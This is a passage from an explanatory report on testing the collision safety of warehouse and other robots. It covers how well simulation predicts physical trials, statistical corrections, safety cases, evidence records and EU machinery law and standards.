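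The two robots can also fail equally often for different reasons. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares the shares of simulated and real trials that stop at each stage. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. Suppose 10% of simulated runs end in a collision because the robot detects the person late, while 10% of physical runs do so because the wheels slip. The failure rates match, but the disagreement is 10%. An engineer who trusted the matching rates would improve the detector without fixing the wheel slip that causes the physical collisions.

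The same study calls a group of trials consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference between simulated and real scores includes zero. Each group has 20 simulated and 20 real scores. If the scores were pass-or-fail, 18 simulated passes and 14 real ones would count as consistent, although the pass rates are 90% and 70%. For a safety decision, the width of the interval matters more than whether it includes zero.

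### Robot arms in SIMPLER

SIMPLER was an early systematic test of whether simulation can rank policies trained on data from real robots. Li and colleagues compared simulated and physical results over about 1,500 episodes with two types of robot. In the main comparison, six policies picked up a can, moved one object near another, and opened or closed drawers. The correlation between simulated and physical results averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on recorded data instead of in simulation gave a correlation of 0.308.

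The researchers first reduced the differences in movement and appearance between the simulation and the real setup. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and copied the colours and textures of real objects onto the simulated ones.

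Making only parts of the simulated images more realistic did not always help. In the drawer tasks, combining the real background with a realistic drawer but leaving the arm unmatched raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050. Even then, simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points on average, so the simulation reproduced the ranking much more accurately than the rates. Li and colleagues say they aimed for correct relative performance, not an exact copy of real behaviour.

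The high correlation is partly due to the choice of policies. One of the six came from the beginning of its training and another from 15% of the way through, and it is much easier to distinguish a barely trained policy from a finished one in simulation than to tell two finished versions apart.

*AutoEval* (2025) later compared SIMPLER with trials that people ran on a physical WidowX robot arm. AutoEval's own automated trials on the physical robot matched the human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER did. AutoEval's developers had an interest in this outcome, but it is also expected, since their system has no simulated images or physics that could be inaccurate.

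These studies measure whether a robot completes its task. They count a dropped can as a failure, but dropping a can usually injures nobody. So even if simulated and physical results match well on task success, that is only indirect evidence that they match well on collisions.

### Simulated failures repeated with a real car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines safety directly, using a scenario that resembles the aisle. A self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers simulated 1,294 variations on a digital copy of a Californian test track. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. This counted as unsafe because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre.

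They picked seven variations and repeated them on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The five unsafe runs in the first row included a collision. Simulation was therefore a good guide to where the real car would have trouble, but a simulated pass was less reliable evidence that the real car would be safe. In the variation that produced the unsafe run in the second row, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away, while the real one came within 1.94 metres. One unsafe run in 15 is also compatible with a true rate of over 30%, and the researchers chose the variations by hand, so the result can't be generalised to the other simulated passes.

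The recordings suggested causes for the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least one second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking.

Repeated runs of the same variation could also differ widely on the track. In one variation, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this spread may have come from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate such errors from the simulator's, the researchers simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. The simulated paths were closer to each other than to the real one, so chance alone did not explain the difference. The simulated car turned more sharply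 than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly.

Eight people spent half a day setting up the track tests and another half day doing around 25 runs, which is more than two and a half hours of staff time per run, including setup.

### Correcting a simulated failure rate

If the tester can afford 100 physical trials, she can use them to correct the rate from a much larger number of simulated runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to this problem. She picks 100 scenarios at random, runs each one both physically and in simulation, and calculates

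corrected rate = simulated failure rate + (physical failures − simulated failures in the pairs) ÷ number of pairs.

The table applies this to two invented simulators. Each completes 4,000 runs in addition to the 100 paired trials, and the physical robot fails in 6 of those 100.

| | Poor match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in 4,000 simulated runs | 2% | 5% |
| Pairs in which both fail | 1 | 5 |
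| Pairs in which only the physical robot fails | 5 | 1 |
| Pairs in which only the simulated robot fails | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs in which neither fails | 93 | 94 |
| Corrected rate | 6% | 6% |
| 95% margin of error | ±4.8 points | ±2.1 points |

With the poor match, the corrected rate is 2% + (6 − 2) ÷ 100 = 6%. To find the margin, the tester subtracts the simulated result from the physical one in each pair, counting a failure as 1. The differences are +1 five times, −1 once and 0 otherwise, and their variance is 0.0584. The variance of the simulated results is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0584/100 + 0.0196/4,000) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

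The 100 physical trials alone would have given 6% ± 4.7 points, so the 4,000 simulated runs added nothing. Four million runs would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the pairs. Simulation adds precision only when the simulated robot fails on the same trials as the physical one. With the close match, the two robots disagree in only one pair, and the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

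These margins assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation with so few failures. The ±2.1-point margin depends mainly on the one pair in which the robots' results differed. An exact calculation for one such pair in 100 allows the true share of such pairs to be as high as 5.4%, so the real failure rate could be around 10% instead of the 8% that the margin suggests. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples, and caution that intervals from simpler methods can contain the true rate less often than stated.

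A rate estimated in simulation can be uncertain even before anyone compares it with reality, especially if the method concentrates on dangerous situations and then adjusts for their rarity. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated one such assessment of a simulated car 100 times and got 100 different estimates.

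The 6% also applies only to the mix of scenarios the tester sampled, which may contain far more close encounters than the warehouse does.

### How much simulation saved in practice

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method that gives the simulated results less weight when they predict the physical ones poorly. With n pairs and k additional simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

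(variance of the physical results ÷ n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between physical and simulated results, trial by trial. In the invented example, ρ is 0.26 for the poor match and 0.91 for the close one. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 narrows the margin by only 13%, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.87.

This is a different correlation from SIMPLER's, which compares the average success of whole policies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting single trials. The paired studies found very different values:

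| Study | What the physical robot did | Pairs | ρ | Benefit of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | An arm put objects on a plate | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer physical trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | An arm put objects in a box, from four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer physical trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same, without the hardest position | 60 | −0.05 | None |
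| Luo and colleagues | A car drove through intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 82.9% lower |
| Luo and colleagues | A four-legged robot followed speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The second and third rows use the same robot, policy and simulator. The simulator correctly predicted that one starting position was harder than the others, but could not predict which attempts from the easier positions would fail. A warehouse simulator might likewise show correctly that dim aisles are more dangerous without predicting which encounters there will end badly.

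The car's result looks excellent, but the simulator had reconstructed recorded drives, and the same driving policy controlled the car in the recordings and the simulation. The test measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which averaged about 10 metres. A precise average does little to help estimate how often that distance falls to zero, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can miss safety-critical cases.

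For the four-legged robot, a small model trained to predict the physical result from the simulated one and the speed command raised the correlation to 0.62. However, training it used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than with physical trials alone. The reported benefit of saving 38% more physical tests seems to leave out the pairs used for training.

Badithela and colleagues took two precautions that a warehouse tester could copy. They used the same random seed for the policy in both trials of a pair, and they averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different starting positions, because a physical object never lies exactly where the file places it. They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible, which is riskier for safety tests. The paired trials correct the resulting overestimate of that policy's success, but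 if a tester adjusted the lighting to suit the old version, the simulation might be biased against the new one. The tester should match the lighting to measurements from the warehouse, not to the robot's success rate.

### Testing inside a learned world model

Building a detailed simulation takes a lot of work. A learned world model replaces the hand-built scene with a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions, so the test is still closed-loop. According to Badithela and colleagues, such models can set up a new scene quickly from text or pictures, but they can hallucinate and still have difficulty reproducing real motion accurately.

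*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* compares the success rates of surgical policies in a world model with their success rates on a physical robot, using correlation, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) and mean bias error. All three measures are based on success rates averaged over many trials, so a tester who wants to correct a failure rate would also need the trial-by-trial correlation between simulated and physical outcomes.

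A world model has two additional problems in the aisle scenario. If it learned from recordings in which robots nearly always stop in time, it could show the robot doing so when the real brakes would have been too slow. It also produces images without true positions, so the pass criterion "no contact while the robot is moving" cannot be checked exactly, and a person or another model has to assess the images. Until paired trials show that the simulated robot fails in the same situations as the physical one, the world model is mainly useful for suggesting scenarios for other tests.

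### The robot's own computer

Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes one part of the gap between simulation and reality by running the robot's software on the computer that will be installed, while a simulator still supplies the surroundings. NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* describes such a test of the forklift system discussed earlier. One machine simulates the warehouse and the camera images. The perception and decision software runs on the intended IGX Thor computer, and the images and decisions travel over a real network. The test therefore includes the computer's actual memory and speed, as well as network delays.

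Suppose the detector takes 0.1 seconds longer on the warehouse robot than on the test server. At the highest speeds, the robot would then fail the scenarios at 2.2 and 2.4 metres, which it passes on the server.

The real computer doesn't pause for the simulator, so the simulator has to keep up with real time, and the tester loses the repeatability of running the two in lockstep. She should repeat each run and discard any in which the simulator fell behind. The brakes, wheels and floor are still simulated. The forklift still follows its fixed path, so NVIDIA says a result validates "the decision path, not a vehicle's response to it".

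### Comparing simulators with each other

Using a second simulator costs less than physical trials and can reveal results that depend on flaws in the first. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested lane-keeping systems for cars. On one 70-metre road, the same system stayed in the lane in one simulator and left it in two others.

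The search program runs every road in two simulators and prioritizes roads on which both show a failure. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, meaning they occurred across the simulators and not just in one. Searching with a single simulator gave 47%, and searching separately with two and merging the results gave 65%.

A valid failure in this sense may still not occur on a real car, because simulators can share a flaw, such as tyres that grip too well. An "invalid" failure may also be real. For example, if only one of two simulators models motion blur, only that one will show the six new failures in the dim aisle. When simulators give different results, a safety tester should find out why before discarding a failure, with a physical trial if necessary.

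Multi-fidelity testing combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both. The pairs of simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. They agreed mostly on safe scenarios, and when they disagreed, the fast simulator had usually missed a failure that the detailed one found. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, the fast simulator gives the driving software the pedestrian's true position, so it can't reveal a missed detection.

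SimFusion trains a model to predict from a scenario's parameters whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. SimFusion uses the fast simulator if agreement seems likely and the detailed one otherwise. In searches of equal length, it found 156 failures on average, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, compared with 74 for a search that used only the detailed simulator. It also needed 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator.

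But when the researchers reran a sample of passes from the fast simulator in the detailed one, 20% turned out to be failures in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario. The method is therefore good at finding failures quickly, but a pass in the fast simulator is poor evidence for a release. The detailed simulator itself only approximates the physical car.

### Spending 100 physical trials

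The tester can't repeat all 405 scenarios on the warehouse floor. If she has 100 trials with a soft dummy, she might divide them like this:

| Scenarios | Trials | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The six new failures, four times each | 24 | Whether the physical robot has the same problem |
| Scenarios near the pass limit | 16 | Whether the limit is where the simulator puts it |
| Scenarios on which two simulators disagree | 10 | Which simulator is right, and why |
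| A random sample of simulated passes | 50 | Whether the simulator misses dangers |

A physical trial can go well by luck, so repeating trials of the new failures matters. On the test track, the simulated failures recurred in five of eight runs. At that rate, one trial has a 38% chance of missing a real problem, and four independent trials have a 2% chance of all missing it.

A few trials near the limit are especially informative, because a small error in the simulator changes the verdict there. The tester should also record the distance left after each stop. With the dusty floor from the first example, a robot that stops with 0.30 metres to spare in simulation would have 0.06 metres in the warehouse. Both runs pass, but the difference in distance shows the effect of the slippery floor.

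Testing a sample of the simulated passes on the physical robot is easy to neglect because most of the trials will be uneventful, but without it the tester would check only the dangers she had already found in simulation. She should draw the sample at random, since she would probably choose scenarios she already worries about. If all 50 trials go well, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the simulated passes, or about 23 of 392, are failures in reality.

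If one of the 50 fails, she should find which part of the gap caused it, fix the simulator and rerun the scenarios that the error could affect. If the cause was glare on a wet floor, for instance, the error could affect every scenario near the loading door.

By design, the table includes more failures and borderline cases than a random sample would, so she can't put all 100 results into the correction formula unadjusted. To get a corrected rate, she needs either randomly chosen pairs or weights that restore the original mix of scenarios. Badithela and colleagues suggest that future methods could concentrate physical trials where simulated and physical results differ more.

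The correction also applies to only one model version. If the old version failed three times as often in the warehouse as in simulation, the new one could fail equally often in both, or ten times as often in the warehouse. Measurements of the floor, the brakes and the computer remain useful after retraining as long as the hardware stays the same, but the paired trials need repeating with the new version.

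## Deciding on release and keeping the evidence

Suppose the team retrains the warehouse robot again, this time with blurred images of people in dim aisles. The third version passes all 405 scenarios in the revised grid and satisfies the release gate. A manager then has to decide whether the robot may drive among people. Besides the pass rate, he needs to know which situations the scenarios cover and what the testers assumed.

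### A safety argument for the aisle

A safety argument, which engineers also call a safety case, sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. Here is a short one for the shelf-end hazard, with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this warehouse, version 3 stops before touching a person who steps out from behind a shelf and becomes visible at least 2.2 metres away. |
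| Simulated evidence | The moving robot touched nobody in 405 scenarios and always braked within 0.3 seconds. New searches with five seeds found no avoidable collision. |
| Physical evidence | The robot needed 0.38 metres to brake on the warehouse floor, as in the simulator. It never touched the dummy in 100 trials, including 50 that the tester drew at random from the simulated passes. |
| Assumptions | People walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. The floor stays clean. Railings at the shelf ends bring people into view at least 2.2 metres away. |
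| What would defeat the claim | A person who jogs, a dusty floor, a gap in the railings, or one collision in a situation that the claim covers |

At full speed the robot needs 2.1 metres to stop, so the claim has a margin of less than 0.1 metres. A person jogging at 2.5 metres per second raises the required distance to 2.8 metres, and the dusty floor from the last section raises it to 2.3 metres. Either condition would invalidate the claim, even though every test passed.

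The manager can also release the robot with a speed limit of 1.0 metres per second at shelf ends. The robot then needs 2.05 metres for the jogger and 1.62 metres on the dusty floor. The claim holds for either problem alone, but not for both at once, which would require 2.25 metres. The speed limit is a setting, so adding it creates a new version, and the team has to rerun the scenarios before release.

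The claim does not cover people who appear closer than 2.2 metres. Only the railings protect these people, so the risk assessment has to list the railings as a protective measure and name someone to inspect them.

### What zero failures in 405 runs shows

If a robot fails in a share p of encounters, its chance of passing 405 independent, randomly drawn encounters is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.74%. Passing all 405 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than 0.74% of encounters, but only if the encounters were drawn independently and at random.

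The tester chose the scenarios from a hazard list. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds would fail 6.7% of the scenarios in the first grid and none in the revised one. Both percentages depend on her choice of distances, and neither is the failure rate in the warehouse.

The true rate could be much lower than 0.74%, because a third of the grid has glare from an open door and the real door may rarely be open. It could also be higher. If 2% of the people who step out are crouching, which the grid never includes, and the robot hits half of them, it fails in 1% of encounters despite its perfect score.

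The runs aren't independent either. All 135 runs in dim light use the same simulated lamps, so one error in how they are modeled could turn many failures into passes. The 50 random physical trials offer some protection against such errors, but up to about 6% of the simulated passes could still be failures in reality, eight times the 0.74%.

Even a valid bound of 0.74% would be too weak for a release. If people step out in front of the robots 20 times a day, that rate would allow about one collision a week. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure, drawn at random from those that occur in the warehouse. The 405 runs show that the simulated robot can handle 405 described situations, each chosen for a reason.

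### A record that someone else can rerun

An outsider can challenge the safety argument only if the team has kept enough to repeat the tests.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The file and its hash, a short code that changes if the file does |
| Code | The exact revision, with all settings and speed limits |
| Simulator build | Version, time step, graphics driver and type of computer |
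| Assets | The 3D models, surface textures, lighting and clothing |
| Seeds | One for each random number generator |
| Hazard list | Its version number, and the link from each entry to its runs |
| Pass criteria | The rules, and the date on which the team fixed them |
| Results | Every run, including failed, invalid and unexercised ones, and every rejected candidate |
| Waivers | All of them, including those for earlier versions |
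| Physical trials | Date, robot, floor, dummy, measured distances and video |

Teams can easily overlook the assets. If an artist slightly lightens the dark coat for another project, the scenario becomes easier even though the file name stays the same.

To check the record, the manager can give it to an engineer outside the team and ask her to rerun ten scenarios without help, including those with the smallest margins. If she has to ask which settings the team used, the record is incomplete. She should also be free to add a scenario of her own, because rerunning the team's tests can't reveal a hazard the team overlooked.

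The European Union's machinery regulation sets a minimum storage time for some of this evidence. A manufacturer's authorised representative must keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years after the machine enters the market, and importers must be able to supply it for the same period. On a reasoned request, importers must also make available any source code or programming logic in the documentation that authorities need to check compliance. Repeating a run with a learned detector would require its weights as well as the source code. Most simulators do not remain easy to install for ten years, so the team should store the recorded positions and images along with the software.

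### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Repeat in simulation | Repeat on the physical robot | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | All stored scenarios on both versions, and a new search | Paired trials | Measurements of the floor, brakes and computer |
| New camera | Update the simulated camera, then do the same as for new weights | Detection distances with a dummy, and paired trials | Measurements of the floor and brakes |
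| New site | Revise the risk assessment, then run old and new scenarios in the new layout | Stopping distance on the new floor, and a sample of trials | Measurements of the camera and computer |
| New simulator | The repeatability check, and all scenarios on the released version | Nothing at first: compare the stored trials with new simulated runs | All physical results |

Adopting a new simulator takes computing time but few physical trials, because the robot hasn't changed. The team should avoid introducing new weights at the same time, because if a scenario failed, they would have to run the old weights in the new simulator to find out which change was responsible.

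A new site can invalidate the safety argument even if the robot is identical. For example, the argument may depend on the warehouse having railings, which no test of the robot would check.

### What European law requires

A robot sold in the European Union in October 2026 still falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The machinery regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. A table by IBF Solutions shows that an official correction moved the date from 14 January, which some older guides give.

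From then on, an outside body has to assess some products before sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of these products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. According to the regulation's introduction, this includes such components inside a complete machine, but not software that cannot learn or evolve.

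It is unclear whether the rule applies to a person detector that learned from data but whose weights stay fixed after release. The detector doesn't evolve while the robot works, which suggests that the rule doesn't apply. But the reasons given for the rule include opacity and dependence on data, and both apply to fixed weights too. A manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before planning its tests.

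In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone these assessments by at least 24 months. The 2026 amendments to the machinery regulation do not include this postponement.

Retraining a robot after its sale can also have legal consequences. The European Union treats a physical or digital change as a substantial modification if three conditions hold:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
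- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes significant new protective measures necessary.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the legal requirements. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. Suppose the warehouse company retrains the robot itself, which the manufacturer had not planned for. The robot now needs 2.7 metres to stop in dim aisles instead of 2.1, and the company has to install barriers. All three conditions probably hold, and the comparison of the two versions is the evidence for the second.

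Planned retraining by the manufacturer is different, since the original risk assessment should already cover it. In that assessment, the manufacturer should describe what may change, such as the training images, and which tests every update must pass, rather than just announce "regular updates".

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to such machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

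EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may therefore have to get a learned safety function assessed before the detailed AI requirements exist. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and considering the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

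The Omnibus also clarifies that software that only improves convenience or performance has no safety function under the AI Act. But the definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers people, so calling a person detector a navigation aid probably wouldn't exempt it.

### Standards, simulation and measurement

ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for machines in general. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their integration into a workplace. It calls for validating the protective measures, traditionally through inspection, practical tests and measurement. BSI, the British standards body, says neither part of ISO 10218 addresses the risks of mobility, so the standard is not enough for the aisle robot. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO has a working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

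These standards are voluntary. If a machine follows a standard that the EU has formally listed, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another solution if it shows in its technical file that the machine meets those requirements, and simulated results can be part of that evidence.

The machinery regulation's sections on moving parts and protective devices specify what the machine must achieve, such as preventing people from reaching parts while they move, but don't prescribe a test method. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to show that the robot responds correctly in hundreds of situations. The team still has to measure the braking distance, the scanner's response time and any contact force on the physical machine, because a simulator only reproduces the values someone gives it. Importers must also test samples of actual machines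 when the risks make this appropriate.

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes an inspection lab that "independently reviews" systems built on the company's safety platform and helps its partners prepare for certification. Because NVIDIA sells the platform, a manager should treat the lab's work as useful preparation, not as a substitute for the outside certifier's judgement.

### Robots that have to balance

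A wheeled robot that loses power rolls to a stop or its brakes engage, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone. ISO is developing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, including four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover integrating the robots into an application.

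The project officially began in May 2025 and is due to finish around May 2028, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on it, so its requirements may still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard too.

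Testers can include falls before 2028. For a humanoid in the aisle, the rule "no contact while the robot is moving" should also cover the time after an emergency stop. The tester can cut the simulated power at different points in the stride and record where the robot lands. Mint reports that the German company Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. The tester could check such a claim by measuring how far from its feet any part of the robot lands, first in simulation and then in a physical drop test.

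### Should a learned model carry the safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether to trust a learned model with a safety function or to limit it with a separate, conventionally verified system. In the aisle, the separate system could be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything enters a fixed zone.

The scanner's main advantage is that retraining the policy doesn't affect it. If the scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds, it prevents contact whichever version of the policy is running, even in the 27 runs of the first grid that the policy could not pass.

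A scanner that measures one horizontal slice near the floor can miss a person leaning into the robot's path from above. It also can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so it may stop the robot constantly in a narrow aisle. A learned detector can recognise people and their posture. Samuel Reeves, the head of Fort Robotics, told Mint that robots need such information and must be able to "trust it to a level where they can make safety decisions". Amit Goel of NVIDIA described a "safety brain" and a "functional brain" that exchange information frequently.

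If the robot has a separate scanner, the tester can replace the policy in simulation with one that always drives at full speed toward the person. If the scanner and brakes stop even this policy every time, the result doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it remains valid after retraining. On the physical robot, she measures the scanner's response and unplugs it to check that the robot stops. The European Union requires that a missing or failed component in a protective device stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting.

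She should still run the 405 scenarios with the scanner switched off, because the scanner would otherwise hide a delay like the second version's 0.2 seconds. She then needs to do runs with the scanner on, because a sudden stop can throw a load onto someone.

If the learned detector performs the safety function, the team has to renew the evidence after every retraining. Unplugging a camera tests only the kind of failure that is easiest to detect. When the detector misses a person in a dark coat, the camera and detector are both still running, so nothing triggers a stop. The team therefore needs evidence of how often the detector misses people, which a hand-picked grid of test cases can't provide.

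Some systems only appear to keep learned models separate from the safety function. In NVIDIA's forklift example, an error in the perception software can leave the conventional protection switched off. The tester should therefore treat any learned model that can switch off or relax a safeguard as part of the safety function.

For the wheeled warehouse robot, the separate scanner is the better choice, since standing still is usually safe and a scanner can detect most people in its path. A humanoid has no equally simple safe state. Its safety system may have to keep it balanced while it stops, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

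### From field incidents to new tests

After release, the team should investigate near misses as well as injuries, because they are more common. Suppose a worker kneels to pick up a dropped scanner and the robot stops only 0.1 metres away. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Save the robot's log, its version number and any video before the robot overwrites them.
2. Replay the log to find out when the detector first reported the worker.
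3. Recreate the event as a closed-loop scenario and run the released version in it.
4. Add kneeling people to the hazard list, and store the scenario with variants in posture, distance and lighting.
5. Decide whether the robots may continue, perhaps at a lower speed, until a corrected version passes.

If the simulated robot stops with a metre to spare, the scenario doesn't reproduce the incident, and the team has to find and fix the difference before relying on a pass.

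Incidents at other companies can also suggest test scenarios. Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. A team with a similar robot could add a simulation scenario in which a child walks within the robot's reach during a programmed movement.

By August 2028, the machinery regulation must also reflect the AI Act's requirements for monitoring products after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The guidance is for providers under the AI Act, but robot makers could use it to prepare.

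Field records also show how often people step out. At 20 encounters a day, three months of operation give about 1,800 encounters. If none ends in contact, and the encounters are roughly independent, the team can be 95% confident that the contact rate is below 0.17% per encounter for that version in that warehouse. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about four years without contact or retraining.
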